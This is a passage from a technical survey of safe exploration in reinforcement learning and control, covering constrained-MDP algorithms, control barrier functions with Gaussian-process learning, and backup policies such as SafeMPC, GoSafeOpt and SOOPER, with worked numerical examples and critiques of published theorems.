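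pessimistic cost = estimated cost + e₁ + He₂

optimistic objective = estimated objective − (3He₁ + H²e₂) / (C − C_b)

The added cost discourages the agent from trying actions it knows little about. The bonus in the second line has to outweigh this effect, so it grows as the gap between the baseline's cost and the limit shrinks. The algorithm is also optimistic about the transition probabilities, since it plans with the plausible model that gives the best objective. That model may make a policy look safer than it is, but the term He₂ is large enough to compensate. While no policy meets the pessimistic limit, the agent runs the baseline.

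In simulations of a three-state system and of video streaming over a wireless link, DOPE's expected cost never exceeded the limit. An algorithm without pessimism about costs learned fastest on the streaming task but far exceeded the limit. OptPess-LP, an earlier algorithm that combined pessimism with only a reward bonus, ran its baseline policy for long stretches and learned much more slowly than DOPE. The two algorithms' guarantees of eventually learning were of the same order, so the difference came from how much optimism each had to offset the margins.

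*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) handles continuous states and inputs, learning the dynamics with a GP or a group of neural networks. A policy qualifies if its expected cost stays within the limit under the worst plausible model. For a set number of episodes, the agent runs the qualifying policy with the most total model uncertainty along its path, calculated under the plausible dynamics that make that total largest. After that, it pursues reward among the qualifying policies. In the first stage, the agent is optimistic about what it could learn, not about reward, so it would explore all three corridors.

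With a Gaussian process and suitable smoothness assumptions, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode with probability 1 − δ, and the final policy is close to the best one the agent can reach. The proven bound on the number of episodes needed grows with the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by 64.

In ten episodes on each of two simulated tasks, a pendulum and a cart-pole, ActSafe incurred no safety costs, whereas the same algorithm without pessimism did, though ActSafe ended with a somewhat lower reward. In tasks where a robot navigates from camera images, ActSafe broke the safety limits much less than earlier methods, and in tasks with rare rewards it did far better than a version that pursued only reward. The image experiments began with 200,000 steps without penalties for unsafe behaviour, because an untrained neural network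 gives no usable safety estimate. The neural networks also use a few samples in place of the full set of plausible models, so the theorem does not cover these results.

### What little slack costs

All these methods start from something safe, and their guarantees weaken as it gets closer to the limit. Call the gap between the limit and the starting policy's expected cost the starting slack (unrelated to the slack variable in some safety filters). For DOPE, the proven number of episodes spent on the baseline alone is of the order

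S²AH⁴ / slack²

with S states and A actions. The video task has 21 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, a limit of 5 and a baseline costing 1, which makes about 550,000 episodes before constants and logarithms. If the baseline cost 4.9, the figure would be 1,600 times larger. DOPE's bound on regret, the total shortfall against the best safe policy, would grow 40-fold, because it is proportional to 1/slack. With no slack, both bounds are infinite.

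In the earlier calculation, the agent has an untried policy that might cost 10. With a baseline cost of 4.9, it can run that policy in only about one episode in 51, and with a baseline cost of 5 it cannot run the policy at all. DOPE also has to know the baseline's cost precisely enough for its margins to fit into the slack. Margins shrink as one over the square root of the number of episodes, so a tenth of the slack requires a hundred times as many episodes.

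In ActSafe's theorem, the agent can expand only from policies whose cost is at least ε below the limit, where ε is the accuracy. If all its starting policies are closer to the limit than that, the theorem gives no guarantee beyond them. Starting 0.1 below the limit therefore requires ε below 0.1, and the proven number of episodes grows at least as fast as 1/ε² as ε shrinks.

Better algorithms can reduce the data needed for safety only so far. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022) proves that any algorithm that must return a policy within ε of the best reward, with no violation, needs at least on the order of SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) samples. Here S and A are the numbers of states and actions, H is the effective length of the task, and ζ, the Slater constant, is the margin by which the safest policy stays within the limit. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained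 MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) states that this bound holds even for a learner that can sample any state and action at will, and gives an algorithm that needs about the same number of episodes while learning from ordinary interaction. If the returned policy may exceed the limit by ε, the algorithm's requirement falls to about SAH³/ε², which does not depend on ζ.

A rough argument connects the two formulas. Suppose the agent knows a policy's cost only to within an error e. To be certain of meeting the limit, it mixes in the safest policy with weight about e/ζ, which can lose up to He/ζ of reward. Keeping this loss below ε requires e to be about εζ/H. Substituting this for ε in SAH³/ε² gives SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²). With ten steps, the strict requirement takes about 100 times as many episodes when ζ = 1 and about 10,000 times as many when ζ = 0.1.

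The bound concerns the safest policy that exists, which may have far more slack than the starting one. It also does not cover safety during learning, when Liu and colleagues' algorithm may break the limit. Shi, Liang and Shroff require safety at every step of learning in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (2023). They prove that regret over K episodes must be at least on the order of the larger of dH√K and H/Δ², where d is the number of features describing the system and Δ is a safety-related parameter of the problem.

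In this lower bound, a small Δ adds an amount of regret that does not grow with the number of episodes. The regret bound for the paper's own algorithm also divides the √K term by Δ, so in that bound the added regret keeps growing as the agent learns. DOPE's bound has the same form. Some of this continuing regret may be avoidable, since an agent that finds a safer policy early could use it as a new baseline with more slack.

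When Bura and colleagues varied DOPE's baseline, regret was slightly lower with less cautious baselines, even though their regret bound grows as the baseline's slack shrinks. A baseline that uses more of the allowed cost probably also performs better during the many episodes in which the agent can run nothing else. A designer choosing between two safe baselines therefore has to weigh the less cautious one's better performance against the faster learning that the more cautious one allows.

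## What can the agent do when no input can be certified as safe?

A safety filter can become infeasible mid-task. The agent can then switch to a trusted controller if it has one. Otherwise, it has to quickly learn more about what its inputs do, because h may be falling in the meantime. It can prevent the problem by probing early, while it can still certify an input, or it can wait until the filter fails and then probe as fast as possible.

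### Does any push surely help?

In the earlier one-input example, a stronger push improved the guarantee only if the estimated gain exceeded β times its standard deviation. An agent with several inputs can also combine them, and Castañeda and colleagues give a test for whether any combination works.

Let w be the column of estimated gains, one for each input, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the errors in those estimates. Suppose the agent pushes with size a in a direction e, where e has length 1. The push adds a(w·e) to the predicted rate of change of h. If the push is large, it also adds about aβ√(eᵀΣe) to the uncertainty margin. The benefit outgrows the margin if

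w·e > β√(eᵀΣe)

Squaring both sides and rearranging gives

eᵀ(β²Σ − wwᵀ)e < 0

The lowest value of the left-hand side over all directions e is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix β²Σ − wwᵀ, attained at the matching eigenvector. The agent therefore only has to check this eigenvalue. If it is negative, a large enough input along the eigenvector, forwards or backwards depending on the sign of its predicted effect, satisfies the tightened barrier condition.

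Suppose a car has separate front and rear brakes, each with an estimated gain of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and β is 2. For one brake alone, the matrix is just the number 4 × 0.36 − 1 = 0.44, so neither brake passes the test. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the smallest eigenvalue for both brakes together is 1.44 − 2 = −0.56, and its direction puts equal force on each brake. A push of size 1 in that direction has a predicted effect of 1.41, which exceeds the margin of 1.2. The errors partly cancel, so the agent can certify the pair although it can't certify either brake alone. If both estimates share the same error, for example because the agent has the car's weight wrong, the smallest eigenvalue is 0 and the pair fails too.

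The test places no limit on the size of the push. In the example, each unit of push is guaranteed to offset only 0.21 of downward drift, so cancelling a drift of 0.1 takes a push of about 0.47. When the eigenvalue is barely below 0, the required push may exceed the force the brakes can supply.

### Probing before the test fails

The algorithm of Castañeda and colleagues keeps the smallest eigenvalue below a trigger level, a negative number close to 0. At each time step, it computes the eigenvalue for the current state. If the eigenvalue is below the trigger level, the safety filter works as usual. Otherwise, the algorithm replaces the agent's proposed input with one along the eigenvector, measures the effect on h and adds the result to the Gaussian process. It also takes a measurement at regular intervals, whatever the input.

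As a car reaches speeds and gaps it has no data for, its old brake measurements become less relevant, so the standard deviation rises and the eigenvalue climbs towards 0. The algorithm probes while the eigenvalue is still negative, so the probe satisfies the tightened condition. Castañeda and colleagues prove that a large enough probe always pushes the eigenvalue back down, provided the new measurement does not reduce the predicted effect in that direction to zero.

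A lower trigger level leaves the agent with more guaranteed control but makes it probe more often. With a single brake, an estimated gain of 1 and β = 2, a trigger level of −0.1 lets the standard deviation rise to 0.47 before the agent probes. The guaranteed gain is then only 0.05, so holding h steady against a drift of 0.1 would take a push of almost 2. With a trigger level of −0.5, the standard deviation stays below 0.35, and a push of 0.34 is enough.

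A suitable trigger level also depends on the units. If force is measured in newtons, one newton changes dh/dt by about 0.0011 for the 1,650-kilogram car. The eigenvalue then can never fall below about −0.0000012, even when the agent knows its brakes perfectly, so a trigger level of −0.1 would make the car brake all the time.

The choice of β matters just as much. For the single brake, with a noise standard deviation of 0.3, five probes of size 1 in one state are enough if β is 7.4. If β is 1,370, which the older formula gave in the earlier comparison, the agent needs about 169,000 of them.

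### One tap at a time

In the cruise-control simulation, the car stayed safe by tapping its brakes. Castañeda and colleagues map the eigenvalue over all speeds and gaps, and the region where it is negative starts small and grows with each tap. The car often comes close to the edge of that region while the car ahead is still far away. A filter that used the nominal model with no margin let the car get too close to the one ahead.

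*Recursively Feasible Probabilistic Safe Online Learning with Control Barrier Functions* (Castañeda, Choi and colleagues, 2022), a revised version of the same work, adds a second simulation with a kinematic vehicle model, which describes a car's motion but not the forces on it.

The guarantee holds only if the test passes at the start. The car with "no prior data" passed because its nominal model already predicted the effect of braking well enough. Castañeda and colleagues say that a few measurements near the starting state would also be enough. An agent that doesn't know whether its input raises or lowers h cannot pass. The guarantee also requires that the input affect dh/dt directly in every state and that the estimated effect never vanish during the run. Nobody can check the second requirement in advance.

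The original theorem covers only the period in which the car's motion has a unique solution, and the proof shows only that this period is longer than zero. One possible obstacle to guaranteeing a longer period is that a trigger can fire too often. A rule might call for a probe after one second, the next after half a second, then a quarter, and so on, which puts infinitely many probes within two seconds. Control theorists call this Zeno behaviour.

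Lederer, Begzadić and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Barrier-Constrained Control of Uncertain Systems via Event-triggered Learning*, prove that their own trigger rules it out. Their controller also switches between performance and learning based on the model's uncertainty, and keeps the barrier condition feasible with high probability. They extend the method to digital controllers, which update their inputs only at sampling times, and account for the system's behavior between updates. Their tests are simulations as well.

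### Probing after the filter has failed

Capone and colleagues do not need a usable direction at the start. Their Gaussian process can begin with a prediction of zero for the whole dynamics, including the effect of the inputs. They assume instead that the true system always has some input that satisfies the barrier condition with an amount ε to spare:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h) + ε

The agent knows ε but not which input achieves it. The algorithm then works as follows:

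1. While some input has a pessimistic estimate of dh/dt above −α(h) + ε/2, apply the safety filter with that stricter limit.
2. When no input does, apply the input with the highest optimistic estimate of dh/dt.
3. Hold that input for a fixed interval Δt, measure the rate of change of the state, and update the Gaussian process.
4. Return to step 1.

Suppose h drifts down at 0.1 per second and an input u between −1 and 1 adds gu to dh/dt. The agent's estimate of the gain g is 0, with a standard deviation of 1, so it doesn't know which direction helps. Let β = 2, α(h) = h and ε = 0.4. The pessimistic estimate of dh/dt is highest at u = 0, where it is −0.1, and the filter allows u = 0 until h drops to 0.3. At that point, the optimistic estimate is 1.9 for both u = 1 and u = −1.

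Suppose the true gain is 1 and the agent happens to pick −1. Then h falls at 1.1 per second. After 0.05 seconds, h has dropped from 0.3 to 0.245, and the agent has a reading of −1.1 with a noise standard deviation of 0.3. Its estimate of g rises to 0.92, with a standard deviation of 0.29. The pessimistic estimate for u = 1 is now 0.24, far above the required −0.045, so the filter is feasible again. The wrong push was as informative as the right one would have been, but holding it for more than 0.27 seconds would have taken the system out of the safe set.

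### The race to the boundary

Capone and colleagues' main theorem compares how many measurements the agent may need with how many it can take before h reaches 0.

When the filter is infeasible, even the most promising input has a pessimistic estimate of at most −α(h) + ε/2. Its optimistic estimate is at least −α(h) + ε, because some input truly achieves that much. The two estimates for the chosen input therefore differ by at least ε/2, and every probe takes place where the model is still quite uncertain. A Gaussian process with a limited information gain can supply only so many uncertain points. Capone and colleagues show that the agent never needs more than N probes in total, wherever it takes them, if

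N > 32β²L_h²Γ / (ε² ln(1 + 1/s²))

L_h bounds how fast h changes with the state, s is the noise level, and Γ is the sum of the maximum information gains over the state variables.

On the other side of the race is distance. When α(h) is below ε/2, every input that passes the filter makes h rise. To get from there to the boundary, the system must lose ground during the probes. In one interval Δt, α(h) can fall by at most L_α L_h L_x Δt, where L_α limits the slope of α and L_x limits how fast the state can change. The agent gets its N measurements in time if

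Δt < ε / (2 L_α L_h L_x N)

The printed theorem reverses this inequality. It requires Δt to be greater than ε/(L_α L_h L_x N), which would permit an interval of an hour. Capone and colleagues explain the result as a requirement to collect data at a high enough frequency, and the last step of their proof works only with an upper limit on Δt. The proof also needs a factor of 2 that is missing from the printed condition.

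For the car, suppose α(h) = h/2 and the speed and gap together change at a rate of at most 13. With a noise level of 0.1 and the earlier values β = 7.4 and γ = 10 for each of the two state variables, the formulas give the following limits on the interval.

| ε | Measurements needed | Longest interval | Reserve distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 129,000 | 0.15 microseconds | 1 m |
| 1 | 32,000 | 1.2 microseconds | 2 m |
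| 2 | 8,000 | 9.3 microseconds | 4 m |
| 4 | 2,000 | 74 microseconds | 8 m |

These figures are too favourable because β and γ grow with the number of measurements. Halving ε quadruples the number of measurements and halves the distance available for taking them, so the interval between measurements has to be eight times shorter.

The last column concerns a way to obtain ε described in *Safe Online Dynamics Learning with Initially Unknown Models and Infeasible Safety Certificates* (Capone, Cosner and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the method. A designer whose barrier has no slack can add a constant to h, which moves the boundary outwards. With α(h) = h/2, an ε of 1 moves it by 2 metres, so the designer has to set the original limit 2 metres back from any real danger. Measurements can't shrink this additional safety margin.

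The 2023 version set the interval by dividing the remaining h by the fastest rate at which h could fall and by the number of planned measurements. Its filter had no ε/2 buffer, so it could fail very near the boundary, and the interval would then shrink towards zero. The 2025 version includes the buffer and fixes the interval in advance, but the system must start with α(h) at least ε.

The 2025 proof also corrects an error in the 2023 proof, which bounds a sum of standard deviations using a result about the sum of their squares. The sum of squares can be far smaller. A hundred standard deviations of 0.01 add up to 1, but their squares add up to only 0.01. The 2025 proof squares the terms before adding them.

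### A simulated car and a simulated drone

Capone and colleagues tested the method in simulations of cruise control and of a quadrotor flying near the ground. Both started with ten data points, used only to fit the kernel's settings, and used an interval of 0.00001 seconds. The researchers chose this interval by hand because the number of measurements given by the theorem can be very conservative. The car had no prior model of its dynamics. The quadrotor's prior model covered how its velocity and rotation change its position and orientation, but not how its thrust affects its motion. The quadrotor had two barriers, one for altitude and one that limited its position, velocity and tilt, and its probes alternated between them.

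The car's filter was often infeasible during about the first six seconds of a 100-second simulation. The quadrotor's filter became feasible again about two seconds into a 50-second simulation, and the drone then hovered in place. Neither system left its safe set in these runs.

Both simulations look easier than the real tasks. The controller that proposes the car's inputs applies ten newtons for every metre per second below the target speed of 24. With the published mass and rolling resistance, this holds the car at only about 9.7 metres per second. If the car in front travels at 14, as in the simulation by Castañeda and colleagues, the follower eventually drops back even without the filter. The quadrotor's thrust acceleration can reach 15,000 in a model where gravity is 9.81, or about 1,500 times gravity, so it can escape from almost any mistake.

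The comparison with random probing is more informative. Capone and colleagues ran 100 simulations from different starting points and at several sampling frequencies, once with their optimistic rule and once with random inputs whenever the filter failed. Both methods left the safe set in some runs at low frequencies, but the optimistic rule did so less often on both systems. They plot the failure rates but don't give the numbers in the text. The 2023 preprint adds that the optimistic rule needed less data on average. The optimistic rule tests only inputs that could turn out to be protective, whereas a random input may test something unrelated to safety.

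Capone and colleagues concede that exploratory inputs can strain a machine, but expect theirs to be acceptable because each one is the safest input under an optimistic estimate. This is less reassuring at the start, when the model predicts zero everywhere. The optimistic estimate then grows with the size of the input, so the first probe is always at one end of the permitted range. A car would begin with full throttle or full braking, and if the range is symmetric, the estimate is the same for both.

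### Can a real machine sample that fast?

With intervals of 0.00001 seconds, the agent has to choose an input, take a measurement and update its model 100,000 times per second. The Gaussian process calculations of Wang and colleagues take up to 20 milliseconds each, which would be about 2,000 times too slow. Six seconds contain 600,000 intervals, so even if the filter fails in only a tenth of them, the agent collects 60,000 data points.

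The measurements are also hard to obtain, because the algorithm needs the rate of change of the state. If a car calculates its acceleration from two speed readings taken 0.00001 seconds apart, each with an error of about 0.001 metres per second, the result has an error of about 140 metres per second squared. An accelerometer measures acceleration directly, but the theorem also assumes that successive readings have independent errors. Readings taken that close together on a vibrating car probably share much of their error, so averaging them would reduce it less than the theorem assumes.

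The agent can sample more slowly if it starts earlier. Capone and colleagues suggest that their method could improve if the agent probed before the filter fails, as it does in Castañeda and colleagues' method. The brake taps can be seconds apart because the car makes them while its brakes are still certified. Probing early reduces performance somewhat, even if the agent never needs the information. If the agent waits until the filter fails, it avoids that loss before then, but it has to probe without a certificate and with less room to spare.

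Combining the two approaches looks sensible. An agent that already has a usable direction could probe early to keep it usable, and an agent without one could use the optimistic rule while h is still large. The rule would then have more distance to work with, and its interval could be longer.

### The barrier has to be right already

Both methods assume that h is a valid control barrier function for the real system, although the agent doesn't know how that system behaves. For the car, this means assuming that it can brake hard enough, which the agent has yet to learn. At 24 metres per second, the gap closes at 10 metres per second. At the edge of the safe set, the car must therefore brake at 5.6 metres per second squared or more to keep h from falling, since 1.8 × 5.6 is about 10. On ice, it might manage only 3. The agent could then learn exactly how its brakes behave and still leave the safe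 set, because no input at the edge would keep the car inside.

Castañeda and colleagues avoid this case in theory by allowing inputs of any size, which makes h valid for any brakes that work at all. They design h from the nominal model and argue that this is reasonable for a large class of systems, because barrier functions tolerate some modelling error. They note that the closest earlier work makes the same assumption. Capone and colleagues limit the inputs, so assuming that h is valid is a stronger assumption for them, and they also require ε.

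The paper offers some ways to relax the barrier requirement. The barrier has to be valid only in the states the agent visits. A designer could also start with a smaller safe set that is easy to control and enlarge it as data come in, or use several candidate barriers and enforce the strictest. Starting small is the most promising option, but it brings back the problem of expanding a certified set, which the paper's algorithm does not address.

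### Feasible again, and still stuck

These methods can end an input stall, but neither chooses probes based on the reward they might make reachable. Capone and colleagues state that they do not address performance, and suggest collecting extra data whenever it is unsatisfactory.

In the 2023 preprint by Capone and colleagues, the agent stops probing as soon as one input passes the filter. Several other inputs, including ones that would earn more reward, may still fail only because the model is uncertain about them. Capone and colleagues note that their simulated car never reached the boundary of its safe set, and they attribute this to the algorithm exploring only while no input passes the filter. The slow controller may be part of the reason. They leave getting closer to the boundary to future work. A car that follows this rule may keep a needlessly long gap indefinitely, because at that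 distance some input always passes and the rule never triggers another measurement.

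## How far does a backup policy let the agent go?

When no input passes the safety filter, most published methods rely on a backup policy, a controller that the designer trusts in advance to keep the system safe or bring it back to safety. Capone and colleagues call this the usual remedy, and they designed their own method for systems without such a controller. A backup also lets the agent try inputs it has never certified, provided the backup could restore safety from every state those inputs might lead to. The agent then needs evidence about the backup and about how far those inputs could move the system, instead of evidence that the inputs themselves are safe.

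### Testing a motor with good brakes

Suppose a car following another has 12 metres to spare, so h = 12. Its brakes are well tested, but the response of its new electric motor has never been measured. In the worst case, running the motor makes h fall at 10 metres per second. With α(h) = h/2, the barrier condition lets h fall at no more than 6 metres per second, so the filter rejects a test of the motor.

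The car can use its brakes for a different check. Suppose they take up to 0.6 seconds to respond, during which h may fall by another 6 metres, and h stops falling after that. This leaves 6 metres for the experiment. Running the motor for half a second lowers h by at most 5 metres, whatever the motor does, so the car gets its first measurement of the motor and still has at least 1 metre to spare.

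The barrier condition limits how fast h may fall at each moment, while the check with the brakes limits how much h can fall in total before the brakes take hold. This check requires no estimate of the motor's effect beyond a worst-case speed, but it requires knowing how long the brakes take and that they work in any state the car might have reached by then.

### Planning a way back at every step

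*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) builds this check into a planner called SafeMPC. The designer supplies a safe region and a backup controller that keeps the agent inside it, such as one that drives a car slowly along the centre of its lane. At each step, the planner looks for a sequence of control rules that, like the pessimistic plans of Prajapat and colleagues, leads back to the safe region under every plausible model. The agent carries out only the first rule and then plans again. If it finds no new plan, it follows the rest of the old one back to the safe region and then runs the backup controller.

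With a backup policy, an infeasible planning problem is harmless, unlike an infeasible safety filter. With high probability, an agent that starts in the safe region stays within its safety limits for the whole run.

Uncertainty accumulates along the plan, which limits how long a plan the agent can certify. In a simplified case with one state variable, suppose the model's error is at most 0.1 per step, and each step also multiplies any existing uncertainty by 1.3. The predicted position can then be off by up to 0.10 after one step, 0.23 after two, 0.40 after three, 0.62 after four and 0.90 after five. If the safe region extends 0.75 to each side of its centre, the agent can certify a four-step plan that aims for the centre, but not a five-step one. If new data cut the error to at most 0.05 per step, it could certify six steps.

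Koller and colleagues found a similar pattern with a simulated pendulum whose motor is too weak to stop it falling over beyond a certain angle. They ran 300 rounds of exploration with plans of one to five steps. With one-step plans, the pendulum could move only slightly outside its safe region, and the information it gained soon levelled off. Four-step plans worked best. With five steps, the uncertainty at the end of the plan was so large that exploration became too cautious, especially early on. The researchers suggest lengthening the plans as the model improves.

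The pendulum could start each round in any state, which real machines rarely allow. Four-step plans also did better in a second test of 200 steps without resets. In both tests, the researchers fixed β at 2, so the guarantee does not cover the results.

### Backups from earlier runs

An agent can also collect backups as it goes. *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2022) searches for the best controller settings for a robot, as SafeOpt does, and starts from at least one safe setting. Whenever the robot completes a run with a safe setting, the algorithm records every state it passed through. If the robot reaches one of those states again, switching to the setting from that run will keep it safe, because what happens next depends only on the current state and the controller.

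The algorithm first expands its certified set as SafeOpt does. When the set stops growing, the algorithm tries the most uncertain setting outside it and monitors the robot throughout the run. Suppose a recorded run had a safety margin of 0.6 from a certain state onwards, this margin shrinks by at most 1 per unit of distance from that state, and the robot can move at most 0.2 between measurements. The algorithm then lets the new setting run while the robot is within 0.4 of the recorded state, and switches to the recorded setting beyond that. If the run finishes without a switch, the new setting is safe, and the algorithm can expand the set from there.

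If settings 1 to 3 and 7 to 9 are safe but 4 to 6 make the robot unstable, SafeOpt starting at 2 never reaches 8, while GoSafeOpt can try it directly. The older GoSafe could also do this, but it had to explore a grid of states, which is difficult with more than three state variables. On a robot arm with seven joints, GoSafeOpt performed considerably better than SafeOpt.

However, the robot can complete an experiment at a distant setting only if the resulting movement stays near states it has already recorded. If setting 8 moves the arm along a very different path, the algorithm intervenes, marks the experiment as failed and does not repeat it, even if setting 8 would have been safe. Sukhija and colleagues suggest that the first safe setting could be one that barely moves the robot, but that would provide backups only near the starting position.

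### Emergency stops and shortened episodes

Some methods use the backup for learning as well as for safety. SAILR (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021, *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*) ends the training episode whenever the backup intervenes. The learning policy therefore trains on an ordinary task with no safety constraint, in which some actions end the episode early. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* that SAILR's guarantee depends on interventions becoming rare over time, which nothing formally ensures.

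They also object to MASE, an algorithm from *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023), because it assumes the agent can make an emergency stop in any state, effectively halting time. A rover crawling over flat ground nearly meets this assumption, but a car travelling at 24 metres per second and braking at 5.6 metres per second squared needs about 51 metres to stop.

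### SOOPER and its cost budget

Wendl and colleagues propose SOOPER (Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL). Its backup is a cautious policy, called the policy prior, obtained from a simulator or recorded data. As in DOPE and ActSafe, each episode has a limit on its expected total cost, here called the budget d. The prior alone stays within the budget, and the agent tries to earn more reward than the prior while also staying within the budget.

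Before each action, SOOPER makes a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following the prior policy for the rest of the episode. It adds this estimate to the cost accumulated so far. If the total is below the budget d, the agent takes the action. Otherwise the prior policy takes over until the episode ends. The table shows an example with a budget of 5, ignoring the discount on later costs.

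| Moment | Spent so far | Predicted cost of the action and then the prior | Uncertainty penalty | Total | In control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First episode, step 20 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 3.7 | Learned policy |
| First episode, step 40 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 5.2 | Prior |
| Later episode, step 40 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 4.1 | Learned policy |

At step 40 of the first episode, the agent can still switch safely to the prior because it passed the same check at step 39. In the later episode, better data have reduced the penalty and the learned policy goes further. At each step, the agent only has to certify one action followed by the prior, rather than the whole learned policy.

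To get the pessimistic estimate exactly, the agent would have to find the most expensive model consistent with its data, which is intractable. SOOPER instead simulates the prior with the model's average prediction and adds λσ to the cost of every step, where σ is the model's standard deviation at that state and action. Wendl and colleagues prove that this overestimates the true cost if

λ = C × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 + √D) × β / s

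C is the larger of the maximum cost per step and the kernel's maximum value, γ is the discount factor, D is the number of state variables, and s is the standard deviation of the random noise in the motion. The factor γ/(1 − γ) appears because an error at one step can affect the costs of all later steps. The penalty is larger for a machine whose motion has little noise, because noise makes a slightly wrong prediction harder to tell from a right one.

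With C = 1, γ = 0.99, D = 4, s = 0.1 and the earlier β of 7.4, λ is about 22,000. If the model's standard deviation is only 0.001 at every step, the penalties add up to about 2,200, although the true discounted cost cannot exceed 100. With this λ, the prior would be in control almost all the time. Wendl and colleagues tried several values of λ in a cart-pole simulation. Higher values made the agent keep to its budget more consistently but reduced its reward. As with choosing β by hand, the safety theorem no longer applies when λ is chosen this way.

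### Budgets and barriers

A budget for the whole episode does not constrain each moment the way a barrier does. In the race-car experiments described below, hitting a tyre uses up budget equal to the car's kinetic energy at impact, so a gentle bump uses little.

The discount also matters, because with γ = 0.99 a collision at step 500 has less than 1% of the weight of one at the start in the theory. Wendl and colleagues report undiscounted totals for their experiments, which count late collisions in full. They leave constraints on particular states to future work.

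The two kinds of constraint also need different backups. Sukhija and colleagues explicitly exclude accumulated costs, because the costs before and after the switch can each be within the limit while their sum exceeds it. SOOPER solves this by keeping a running total.

### Learning in a simulation that ends early

The agent trains the learned policy in its own model of the environment. A simulated episode ends when the switching rule would call the prior, and the agent then receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of the prior's return from that state. The simulated problem has no separate safety constraint, so standard reinforcement learning methods can solve it.

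The final reward, credited when the prior takes over, affects how readily the agent explores. Suppose a cautious route earns 45. A shortcut could earn 60, but the model is still so uncertain about it that the prior would take over after the agent has earned 10, then collect another 30. SOOPER uses that 30 as the final reward, which gives the shortcut a value of 40, so the agent will try it if the bonus for gathering information is slightly more than 5. If the final reward were zero, the shortcut's value would be 10 and the bonus would have to exceed 35. With a penalty of 50 for handing over to the prior, the bonus would have to exceed 85. Wendl and colleagues note that earlier methods, including SAILR, treated the final reward as a setting for the designer to tune.

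SOOPER adds a bonus proportional to σ to every simulated reward. Part of the bonus encourages the agent to look for better rewards, and part encourages it to take measurements that will delay the switch to the prior, even where the expected reward is low. The simulated episode ends at the switch, but on the real system the prior continues the task and the agent records what happens.

### What the theorems cover

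The safety theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. It assumes Gaussian noise in the motion, dynamics that the kernel can represent with a known bound B, known Lipschitz constants, and a prior that is safe under every model the agent initially considers possible.

The second theorem concerns the regret over N episodes, including the reward lost while the agent explores, whereas ActSafe's reward guarantee covers only the final policy. SOOPER's regret is at most of the order

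Γ^(7/2) √N

where Γ is the maximum information gain. If Γ grows slowly, the average loss per episode tends to zero. The reason is that the best policy really is safe, so as uncertainty shrinks, the switching rule interrupts it less and less.

This bound is useful only in the very long run. With a squared exponential kernel, four state variables and two inputs, Γ grows roughly as (ln N)^7. If every constant were 1, it would take about 10^120 episodes for the bound to fall below N, the total loss of an agent that loses 1 in every episode.

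The constants are not 1, either. The regret bound grows with the inverse square of the cost margin that remains when the best policy hands over to the prior at the least favourable moment. It also depends on how much the prior varies its own inputs. To learn about the actions of the best policy, the proof relies on the prior sometimes taking similar ones at random. The proof therefore includes a factor of

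p (2πa²)^(m/2) × exp(W²/(2a²))

where a is the standard deviation of the prior's random inputs, m is the number of inputs, W is the largest distance between two permitted inputs, and p is the highest probability density that the best policy gives to any action. With two inputs between −1 and 1, W² is 8. The factor is then at least 86 if a = 1 and at least 3 × 10^18 if a = 0.3, and the regret bound grows with its square. A prior that does nearly the same thing every time provides almost no evidence about anything else, like the cruise-controlled car that hardly touches its brakes.

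### Simulations and a real race car

In practice, Wendl and colleagues use a group of neural networks as the model and take the disagreement between the networks as σ. The theorems don't cover this version, so the evidence for it has to come from the experiments.

The main comparison tested SOOPER against SAILR and two standard methods for constrained problems on five simulated tasks, including walking robots and navigation between obstacles. The two standard methods offer no safety guarantee during learning. All the algorithms started from the same prior, which came from a version of each task with somewhat different dynamics, introducing errors like those of a real simulator. The researchers ran each algorithm with five random seeds and estimated its reward and cost from batches of 128 trajectories. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout training on every task, and it matched or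 beat every other algorithm that did so.

SOOPER also stayed within its limit on a cart-pole task with 64-by-64-pixel camera images, and on a navigation task where the prior came from 2 million recorded transitions. The agent remained safe when the researchers added random disturbances of up to 0.25 to inputs that range from −1 to 1, although the prior had not been trained with them.

In the hardware test, a remote-controlled race car had to reach a goal behind three tyres, with 60 control steps per second. The prior came from a physics simulator. Over five seeds, SOOPER ended with about twice the prior's reward and stayed within the cost limit throughout training. It also improved safely when the prior came from 25,000 transitions recorded on the real car. The simulator-trained policy had collected those transitions, so this prior depended on an earlier one. The results cover only one car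 and one task, and five seeds are too few to confirm a small failure probability.

In a navigation task, Wendl and colleagues halved the goal's radius from 0.3 to 0.15, which made the goal harder to find. They compared two backups, a prior policy trained on the larger goal and a simple one that brakes the robot. With the braking backup, an agent that started from the trained policy kept to the limit but learned more slowly than SOOPER. Agents that learned from scratch failed to reach a good policy within 200 episodes, even with the trained policy as their backup. A good backup was therefore not enough in this task, and most of the benefit seems to have come from starting with a good policy.

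### When the backup causes the stall

For the car with the new motor, how far the agent can explore depends on what the designer knows about the backup. If the brakes might take 1.2 seconds instead of 0.6, they could use up all 12 metres, and the car can't test the motor at all. The deadlock then returns because of uncertainty about the brakes rather than the motor. If the designer assumes 0.6 seconds but the brakes take 0.9, the half-second test can leave the car 2 metres outside the safe set, and the backup takes over too late.

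Backups that designers can trust are also hard to obtain. Koller and colleagues acknowledge that a suitable safe region and controller are difficult to find for general systems. SOOPER uses a simulator or a data set to find the backup, but the designer must then state how wrong the simulator might be. If the stated error is too small, the prior policy may be unsafe on the real machine. If it is too large, a policy that is safe in every case may be very cautious or may not exist.

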